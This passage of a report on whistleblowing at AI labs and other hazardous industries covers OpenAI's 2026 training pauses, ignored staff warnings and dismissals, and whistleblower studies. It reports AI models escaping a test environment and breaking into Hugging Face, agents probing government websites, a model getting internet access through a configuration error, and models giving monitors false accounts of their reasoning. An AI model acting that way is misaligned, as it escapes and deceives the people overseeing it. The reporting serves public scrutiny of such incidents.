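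The Axios report mixed facts and judgements. The existence of powerful unreleased models was already known, because an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The more important revelations were that people inside both companies were debating whether to release future models, or train them at all, and that internal models were reportedly hard to contain in tests. Axios gave no test results that an outsider could examine.

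More than two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, and a reporter can compare their accounts. Still, some of them worked outside the two companies, which together employ thousands of people, so readers can't tell from the article whether "many" means 5% of the staff or half.

Neither company denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. The article did not cause these measures, which came before it. The same employees' complaints inside the companies may have contributed to them, but there is no public record of that.

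Anthropic's point about internal models matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased at the time. A company that withheld a model from the public, temporarily or permanently, could still use it to write code and train its successors, and fewer outsiders could test it.

### Are these warnings only opinions?

Critics can reasonably object that most of these people have offered opinions, such as a 50% chance of disaster, which nobody can check the way a nuclear inspector could check Millstone's logs. Coxon and Turner gave different figures, and other insiders think the problem is fixable. People who resign in alarm are also likely to be more worried than those who stay, although those who stay may be reluctant to believe their own work is dangerous.

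Some politicians see the subject as scaremongering. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. This criticism is easier to make of an executive with shares to sell than of Coxon, who left before his shares vested.

The objection is strong against the forecasts, but the same people also made several claims that someone with access could check.

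| Claim | Source of the claim | What could confirm or refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leavers who refuse to sign lose their vested equity | OpenAI's exit papers, 2024 | The papers themselves |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | Coxon | Records of who reviewed each change, and for how long |
| Google signed the Pentagon deal before policy staff had finished reviewing safeguards | Turner | Dates on the contract, drafts and emails |
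| Advanced models sometimes give monitors a false account of their reasoning | Axios' sources | Test transcripts, compared with what the models did |
| Humanity will probably lose control of AI | Coxon | Nothing available in advance |

Only the first claim led directly to a change, and it was the only one whose documents the public could read. The claim about code could be the most useful to a regulator. But no general rule sets how carefully a person must read AI-written code, so an inspector who confirmed Coxon's account might find no violation.

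A judgement can still be right even if it isn't based on a rule. Lochridge had not proved that the Titan's hull was unsafe when he asked for a scan. Dwyer's answer to the City Council allows for a similar request. If OpenAI should train only models it has an extremely strong case for controlling, it should be able to show that case to an outside expert before training starts.

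## OpenAI in 2026: ignored warnings, training pauses and dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. OpenAI later paused training twice, and the public learned of the emails only during the second pause. This order of events makes it easier than usual to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the incidents.

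| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | OpenAI dismisses a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" |
| Months before July | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring, and the executives put the release schedule first |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 staff of AI companies publish a statement on slowing AI development |
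| By 30 July | Sam Altman says the breach forced OpenAI to pause training |
| 7 August | OpenAI stops work on its coming model Astra that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week halt to some training and says its largest run is still on hold |
| About 20 September | The second pause begins |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces the second pause |
| 29 September | The New York Times reveals the two employees' emails |
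| 1 October | Training resumes, and the press reports that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman about the dismissals |
| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI |

### The emails

The New York Times saw the messages and described them in a report that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Ed Pierson had met similar resistance at Boeing when he asked his boss to stop the 737 production line.

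In principle, someone with access could have checked this claim by listing OpenAI's test systems and seeing which ones had monitoring. But the employees told only executives, who could delay the tests but also had a release date to meet.

Later evidence suggests that the employees were right. On 10 August Rep. Casar's office published a letter in which members of Congress asked OpenAI about reports that it ran models under evaluation on a separate system, without monitoring by default. OpenAI's response to the breach also supports the employees' view, because the company began to require monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at or above a certain level use tools, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes").

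Better monitoring might also have stopped the breach. In late October OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, and that they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That is plenty of time to switch off a test. However, OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what had happened, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar case. The two employees may also have been asking for less thorough monitoring. The replay makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in.

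The Times also found that OpenAI at first disregarded independent security researchers' reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages. The flaws concerned ordinary computer security rather than the testing of models, but the company's disregard of the reports makes it less likely that the reply to the emails was a single lapse by busy executives.

### What set off the first pause

Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI into the first pause in its model training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

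OpenAI added a second reason in August. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached this threshold, and it stopped any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) ("OpenAI announces another pause in frontier training?"). OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the breach and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had shown the growing risk.

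For two weeks, OpenAI paused only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and only on the newest models it was preparing to release. By 18 August some of this training had resumed, though the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so OpenAI lost little in immediate sales from the pause.

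The new monitoring may require more resources. 财联社 described classifiers that check every token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces and pass anything odd to an automated investigator. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, so models running on 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more for monitoring.

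Staff still have to act on the alarms. They pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The Next Web (2026) reported that, around the start of September, OpenAI told House Democrats it was building automated shutdown.

刘 quoted online critics who suspected that the pause was marketing, or that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily rule this out, because only OpenAI could see the runs. But the breach was real, and the company had commercial reasons not to slow down. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and investors were reportedly disappointed.

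Politicians were pressing OpenAI too, but mostly after the pause began. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). By then Altman had said training had stopped. Congress may have given OpenAI a reason to publicise and extend its measures in August, but it probably did not prompt the first ones.

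### Whether staff pressure counted

Executives had read the two emails months before the first pause and carried on, so the emails did not directly cause it. The emails may have helped after the breach, when the same executives had to decide what to fix and already had a description of the fault. No public document shows that they consulted it.

The better evidence of staff influence is a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Eventually, 394 people at OpenAI signed. The signatories did not ask the company to stop a particular training run, and they disclosed no hidden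 danger. The statement came out at most two days before Axios reported Altman's remark about the pause, which leaves little time for it to have been the cause.

The employees' statement may have affected what OpenAI did next. OpenAI responded with a statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that OpenAI hoped to help develop the means to do so. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, according to her and two colleagues. Three weeks after the employees' statement, OpenAI used the word in the title of its post about the August measures.

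That is modest evidence, because a company can use its employees' language without changing its plans. But executives who wanted to slow down could now point to hundreds of staff who agreed, and those who didn't had to worry about losing some of those staff. Staff pressure probably made it easier for OpenAI to prolong the pause and discuss it openly. There is no sign that it would have led to a pause without the breach.

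### The second pause and the return to training

In late September, disclosures about OpenAI's agents came one after another. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of other incidents. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm. Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

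On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, according to an Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The agents' behavior on those websites appears to have prompted the pause.

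Later reports point to a different incident. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training because a research model had got limited access to the internet in September by exploiting a configuration error. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. If so, the pause began around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. The bad publicity may have influenced when OpenAI announced the pause, but the model's internet access better explains why the company stopped training.

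The Times published its report on the emails nine days after that starting date. Its reporters may have contacted OpenAI earlier, and questions from the press had prompted Theranos and Meta to act before any story was published. But OpenAI had just found a model online that should not have been there, two months after the worst breach in its history, so it had enough reason to stop without pressure from the press.

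OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 23 October it announced that it had tightened security, barred internet access during frontier training, and then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If Radar Digital's date for the restart is right, training had already been running for three weeks when OpenAI announced it.

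Both pauses count as temporary halts on this report's scale, and OpenAI kept some safeguards after each one. But OpenAI chose when to stop, set the condition for restarting and decided when it had met that condition. No outsider had a role in OpenAI's decision comparable to the NRC's at Millstone, whose owner needed the NRC's permission to restart. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

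### Three dismissals

In the week that training resumed, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

The researchers gave their side in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in posts on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the reasons each researcher described.

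| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and senior people knew about his work |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

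OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not published the details. Korbak said he got nothing in writing.

Part of the dispute concerns Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation that had examined records of the breach. According to Constantin, OpenAI checked the three employees' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Many people who work on security use this setting routinely, but it looks bad and removes the evidence that could show who is right. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to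 anyone outside the company.

There were rumours of a leak as well. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about a technique behind Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. The three denied being the source and said the article had damaged their work, because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the breach investigation. That makes it harder to believe that every rule was clear, and easier to imagine that they shared something the company thought they shouldn't have. The policies in force in August and a list of what each person sent to whom would settle the question fairly easily. OpenAI has the policies and may have part of the list.

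It is also uncertain whether the three were whistleblowers. They made an external report if they told an outside expert about a danger without permission, but they were doing ordinary work if OpenAI had asked them to brief METR. Even an external report may not be legally protected. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, argued that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thought that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the three.

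### The effect on colleagues

The researchers' main complaint was that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had left colleagues still at the company afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were. Wang thought staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI answered in an internal memo that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

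Such an effect is plausible but hard to measure, because an employee who decides not to send an email leaves no record of that decision. Some insiders still spoke to Axios for its November article, so the dismissals evidently did not silence everyone. Those insiders stayed anonymous, and David Robinson published his criticism only after he resigned. But such caution was already common before October. Several signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had also withheld their names.

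The damage could be greatest in unreported conversations between employees and outside investigators. Investigators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which matter. If Korbak's successor answers METR's questions only after checking each reply with a lawyer, the next investigation will be slower and may miss things. METR and Redwood had six days of access after the Hugging Face breach and described their own investigation as brief.

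The open letter called on OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. That is easy to say, but the company would find it awkward to back out of admitting auditors after promising twice to do so.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

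OpenAI had already dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee". Sayidali and colleagues report that she denies the accusation.

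The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, because a person can object to a product and also mistreat a colleague. OpenAI's stated reason was specific, unlike its account of the October dismissals. Records of how the company treated others accused of the same conduct would help, but they are normally confidential. Sayidali and colleagues argue that outsiders can almost never prove retaliation in such cases, and that employees decide for themselves whether it occurred.

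Her case also differs from the emails about monitoring because a senior manager who objects to a launch can make it harder to go ahead, whereas executives could ignore two employees and run the tests anyway. It is unclear whether she affected the plans for adult mode. If she did, her internal report would have succeeded even though she lost her job for making it.

### Congress, regulators and the promised assessors

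On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, led dozens of House Democrats in demanding information from OpenAI about monitoring, including the logs of the breach. OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to its public reports and the outside investigation. Casar called the response insufficient because the company had not released the logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

With new information from the leaked emails, he and 19 other Democrats wrote to Altman again on 29 October, this time about the dismissals. They noted that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.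 OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed.

The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. No answer is publicly known. As members of the House minority, they could embarrass OpenAI but not compel it to reply.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. The agency had begun its inquiry in the summer, so neither the emails nor the dismissals can have prompted it. Its lawyers may have learned from them what to request, much as the lawyers who sued Meta did from Haugen's papers.

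Independent evaluators could eventually matter more than any single subpoena, because they would be present before something goes wrong. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving them wider access. The fired researchers describe the promise as ongoing access like an employee's. That would be a large change from six days, and would add oversight if it lasts. OpenAI made the promise in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while the industry was still dealing with the summer's break-ins and before the Times published the emails. But OpenAI could limit what the evaluators see, and nothing in the promise lets them stop a training run.

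### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the beginning of October, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. The subpoena came only days after the Times report, but such an inquiry usually takes longer to prepare.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The two employees had told executives much the same thing before the breach. Their emails would be valuable evidence of what OpenAI knew, because the incidents can show that the monitoring failed but not that anyone had been warned.

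It is still unclear how much the lawsuit relies on insiders. A state investigator who has read about an email in a newspaper can demand the original and the executives' reply without the help of the newspaper's source. The state could also call the two employees as witnesses. If Bullock is right about California law, they would be better protected when speaking to the attorney general than the three researchers were when they spoke to outside safety groups.

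## What studies of many whistleblower reports show

Surveys, company hotlines and regulators' files cover thousands of reports, most of which never reached a newspaper. They can show what happens after an ordinary report, which the eight cases cannot. In recent Norwegian surveys, nearly four in ten employees who reported wrongdoing said that reporting helped fix the problem. American regulators confirm a smaller share of the safety allegations they receive. Almost none of this research records whether a dangerous activity stopped.

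### A theory of effective reports

After their work on defining whistleblowing, Near and Miceli proposed a theory of when it succeeds in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995). They complained that research on what gets wrongdoing stopped was "woefully absent", and thought it inappropriate to encourage reporting without such research. They called a report effective to the extent that the wrongdoing ends within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report.

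"At least partly" means that a report can count as effective even if an accident or an inspection also contributed, although someone still has to show that the report did. "Reasonable time" is vaguer. At Millstone, more than three years passed between George Galatis's first memo and the NRC's approval of a lawful way to move the fuel. That delay might be tolerable for a fuel pool, but not for a laboratory sending out wrong blood test results every day. The definition also leaves out side effects. Unit 1 stayed shut mainly because of other faults, so most of its shutdown would not count towards the effectiveness of Galatis's complaint about fuel.

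The theory has five groups of factors.

| Factor | A report should work better when |
| --- | --- |
| The whistleblower | Others find the person credible, and the organisation needs them |
| The recipient | The person who gets the report has power and supports it |
| The wrongdoer | The person responsible has little power or credibility |
| The wrongdoing | The evidence is convincing and the act is clearly illegal |
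| The organisation | It does not depend on the wrongdoing, and its culture favours reporting |

Power here mostly means that other people depend on you. OceanGate's engineering director had this kind of power over Stockton Rush, but David Lochridge did not. Near and Miceli also expected anonymous reports to be less effective, since the recipient can't judge the source's credibility. Strong evidence should help because it makes it harder for managers to call the dispute a difference of opinion.

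A firm that depends on the wrongdoing, as Theranos depended on its device, will probably resist hardest. It is therefore hard to predict how the seriousness of the wrongdoing affects the outcome, because a grave danger gives a regulator more reason to act but may also give the company more to lose by admitting it.

### Surveys of people who reported

*What Makes Whistle-Blowers Effective?* (Miceli and Near, 2002) tested parts of the theory using three field studies and found only partial support. People with some leverage, such as those whose jobs called for reporting, tended to be more successful, though not consistently. In surveys of this kind, the whistleblower describes both the circumstances and the result. Someone whose report worked may remember the evidence as stronger and the boss as more supportive than they were, which would create a correlation even if neither affected the result.

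Norway has the best series of national surveys. Skivenes and Trygstad used Norway as their test case in *When Whistle-blowing works* (2010), and their later *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2015) analysed answers from 6,000 employees. They found that individual sources of power had little impact, while the power attached to a person's position and the institutions around them mattered more. This supports only part of Near and Miceli's prediction. The finding is also a correlation, which could arise because people in strong positions choose to report problems that are easier to fix.

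In *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, Trygstad and Ødegård (2019) compared their survey for the research institute Fafo with earlier ones. The figures below are shares of those who had reported something.

| Survey | Said the report helped fix the problem | Suffered retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 51% | 18% |
| 2010, Fafo | 50% | 13% |
| 2010, another team | 59% | 7% |
| 2013 | 52% | 12% |
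| 2016, Fafo | 36% | 25% |
| 2018, Fafo | 39% | 19% |

The three Fafo surveys are the safest to compare because they asked the same opening question, about unethical or illegal conditions in the past year that "ought to have been halted". In the 2018 survey, 16% of the 3,955 respondents had seen such conditions, and about half of those had reported them. The 39% therefore comes from at most about 330 people, so its margin of error is roughly five percentage points. The fall from 50% is too large to be sampling error alone.

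Companies may not have become worse at responding. Trygstad and Ødegård suggest employees may have become slower to call something wrongdoing, so that the remaining reports concerned more serious matters and more powerful people. They also think the climate for criticism may have worsened. Nearly seven in ten respondents who had seen wrongdoing in 2018 said a manager was responsible.

The same survey asked managers, safety delegates and union representatives about reports they had received. Seven in ten of them said they had dealt with the matter, while four in ten of the people who had made reports said that reporting helped. The two groups were not describing the same reports, and a manager can deal with a complaint by finding it groundless. Still, the gap is a reason to distrust a company that judges its hotline by the number of cases closed.

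The figures may be too high for other countries and are hard to apply to hazardous technology. Anne Oline Haugen notes in *Smothered paradoxes swamped procedures* that Norway scores high on effectiveness and low on retaliation by international standards, which she attributes partly to the Nordic labour model. Engelstad and Trygstad (2024) found in *Whistleblowing* that Norwegian reports between 2016 and 2022 largely concerned psychosocial problems, such as destructive management. A bullying manager may be harder to deal with than a corroded valve, which can be replaced with a standard part, but replacing the valve might mean shutting down a plant.

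### Who exposes fraud, and what happens afterwards

Researchers who distrust self-reports use records instead, and the best records concern fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that the companies didn't reveal themselves, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

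Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the False Claims Act, which gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. The Act applies to much of American health care because the government pays for it. The comparison suggests that rewards lead more people to report fraud, although health care fraud may also leave better records. It cannot show how often a report ends a fraud, because the sample contains only frauds that someone exposed. Even among these successful whistleblowers, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

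Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, came closer to measuring whether conduct changes. He used complaints to OSHA from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct, and compared those companies with similar ones that had no complaint. Accounting irregularities and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies relative to the others, and the difference lasted for at least two years.

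This is the most encouraging result in the fraud literature because the measure comes from companies' accounts rather than people's memories. The comparison also removes trends that affected every company. But complaints don't arise at random. Employees may complain when misconduct is at its worst and likely to fall anyway, and a company under suspicion may also have changed its managers or auditors for other reasons. Wilde's study makes it plausible that allegations deter misconduct, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall they caused.

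Call and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, combined records of employee allegations with American enforcement cases over financial misrepresentation. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger fines and longer prison sentences. Insiders probably help investigators find evidence, as Erika Cheung helped the prosecutors of Theranos. But they may also be more likely to report the largest and most provable frauds, which would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower. The sample leaves out allegations that never led to enforcement, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new complaint is to produce a case. Penalties can also come years after the harmful activity has stopped, as Elizabeth Holmes's conviction did.

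### What company hotlines achieve

Internal whistleblower reports seldom become public. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million confidential reports from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. They measured how much employees used each firm's system and what lawsuits and fines the firm later faced.

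In one study, a typical increase in internal reports (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years. The results suggest that a rise in reports often means employees trust the system, rather than that misconduct is rising. That trust might come from good managers, who would also avoid lawsuits in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that an extra report prevents a lawsuit. It also didn't track whether each reported problem ended.

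In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of about 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about misconduct. At roughly a fifth of the companies, he met an obstacle to making a report. Because he wrote the inquiries himself, the companies could not blame a vague or difficult employee. The experiment is good evidence of whether a report gets through, but it could not show whether a company would stop a harmful practice, because the practices in the inquiries were not real.

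A written policy is therefore weak evidence of a working channel. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI companies about their policies, including whether they protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. The answers can reveal a bad policy, but a company with a good one might still have a faulty reporting channel, as a fifth of the companies in Soltes's study did.

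### How often safety regulators confirm a report

Nuclear power and aviation have the most useful numbers on danger because their regulators count the allegations they receive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides each allegation into one or more "concerns" and calls a concern "substantiated" if it finds it to be true.

| Regulator and period | What it counted | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
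| NRC, reactors, 2020–2024 | Individual concerns | About 22% |
| NRC, users of nuclear materials, 2020–2024 | Individual concerns | About 47% |
| NRC, reactors, January 2022 to mid-2026 | Allegations with at least one confirmed concern | About 17% so far |
| FAA, 2020–2023 | Whistleblower complaints that led to a finding of a violation | About 8.5% |

The first two rows come from the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. In 2024 alone the rates were lower, at 18% for reactors and 39% for materials, though some of that year's materials concerns were still open. The third row is calculated from two newer NRC lists. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (CY means calendar year) contains 737 allegations, and the list of substantiated ones contains 128. Millstone, which now runs two reactors, accounts for nine of the 737 and none of the 128.

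The FAA figure comes from a Seattle Times analysis of 728 complaints. The agency dismissed nearly four in ten before fact-finding, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. Without those, the share that led to a finding of a violation rises to about 14%. The FAA disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed, the aviation magazine Flying reports.

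These percentages don't measure the share of whistleblowers who were right. The FAA dismissed some complaints because they lacked enough information or repeated earlier allegations, so if two engineers reported the same real fault, the second report could count as unconfirmed. An NRC inspector could not evaluate one anonymous report of a climate of fear at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois because it was too vague. A confirmed concern is also not necessarily dangerous, as the case of Boeing's missing parts showed.

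### What regulators do after confirming one

In late 2024, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* listed 32 allegations since 2020 that had led to a violation, an order or another formal action. The NRC had substantiated about 142 allegations in the same period, which would mean that fewer than one in four led to formal action.

However, that rate is unreliable because the NRC's later lists do not agree with it. The November 2025 list has only three reactor allegations, while the June 2026 list has nearly every substantiated one. For River Bend, a plant in Louisiana, the first list has seven allegations, the November 2025 list has none, and the June 2026 list has eleven. The lists cover slightly different years, but that cannot explain differences this large, so the NRC probably changed what it counted.

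Individual cases show the usual response more clearly. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to twenty in 2024. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The NRC did follow-up inspections, and in March 2025 inspectors found no new problems with the safety culture. At Quad Cities, where allegations rose from three to eleven, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the climate adequate.

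The NRC treats many external reports as a possible sign that staff are afraid to speak up internally, while Stubben and Welch found that companies with many internal reports tend to have less trouble. The two are consistent if employees complain to a regulator when they no longer trust the company's own channels.

More serious cases go to the agency's investigators. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records 62 completed investigations, 25 of them about retaliation. One investigation found that a senior reactor operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate records about a significant event. The company accepted a binding order, and the NRC cited two former operators for violations. The report describes no case where the NRC ordered a reactor to shut down, so these outcomes count as investigations and added oversight on the scale used for the eight cases.

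### Data on AI company staff

No comparable figures exist for AI companies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 appeal, notes that none of the major companies publishes data on how internal reports turn out. Many current and former staff interviewed for the appeal did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. These interviews show what some employees fear, but without a representative sample they cannot show how common the fear is.

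AIWI, the support group for AI whistleblowers, has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how companies evaluate reports. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are publicly known. Anonymity will make the answers more candid, but it will also make it harder to verify who is responding, so the survey includes questions about details that only an insider should know. People with a grievance may still be the most willing to complete the ten-minute survey.

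AIWI also reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of the 22 involve named people, and AIWI says the company made some change in all six. That doesn't amount to a 100% success rate, because AIWI chose the cases and even a small change counts as "some change". In one of the six, Shane Jones warned about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator. Microsoft updated its safety features but never withdrew the product.

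### Why halts are missing from the numbers

The results of archival studies of fraud cannot simply be applied to dangerous technology. Fraud is already illegal, and it leaves accounts that investigators can examine years later. A company can also usually stop falsifying its accounts without closing a factory. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous activity has none of these advantages, so the fraud results probably overstate that employee's chances of changing what the company does. An imminent danger might make a regulator act faster than fraud would, but no study has measured by how much.

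Few researchers have recorded whether companies halted operations after a report. In the Norwegian surveys, researchers asked whether a report helped to correct the problem, which could mean anything from an apology to a closed production line. The NRC's lists put violations, orders and warning letters in one category and have no category for reactor shutdowns. Even the best-known shutdown after a nuclear whistleblower's complaint, at Millstone, might not have appeared in such a list as a halt, because Northeast Utilities shut down all three reactors itself.

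Better records would be of limited help because halts are rare. If one in 200 reactor allegations led to a shutdown, the 737 allegations the NRC received in four and a half years would have led to about four. With so few shutdowns, a single accident or a strict new inspector could change the result. A researcher could still learn something by comparing the NRC's allegations, which it publishes by plant and year, with the dates when reactors went offline, then reading the inspection reports for the plants where the two coincide.

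## Who AI lab employees can tell, and who could order a stop

Managers at an AI lab can stop a test or a training run within hours. Almost everyone else an employee might tell can only ask questions, publish, fine the company or take it to court. The US Commerce Department and the European Union's AI Office can force a company to withdraw a released model, but no outside body is known to have stopped a lab from training a model.

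The table shows the position in early December 2026 of an employee in California, where most of the leading American labs are based.

| Recipient | Does the law protect the report? | What the recipient can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers and company channels | Yes for suspected violations; for lawful dangers, only if safety staff report a catastrophic risk | Stop a test, a training run or a release |
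| Board or its safety committee | Probably the same as for managers | Overrule managers |
| California's attorney general | Same as for managers | Demand documents, sue for penalties, ask a court for an order |
| Federal agencies | Same as for managers | Subpoena records; the Commerce Department can block some releases |
| Congress | Probably, for suspected violations | Hold hearings, subpoena records, pass laws |
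| EU AI Office | Mainly for staff with European contracts | Demand documents, test models, impose fines, restrict a model's sale in the EU |
| Outside experts | Generally no | Check the claim, if they can get access |
| The press | Generally no | Publish |

### What SB 53 protects

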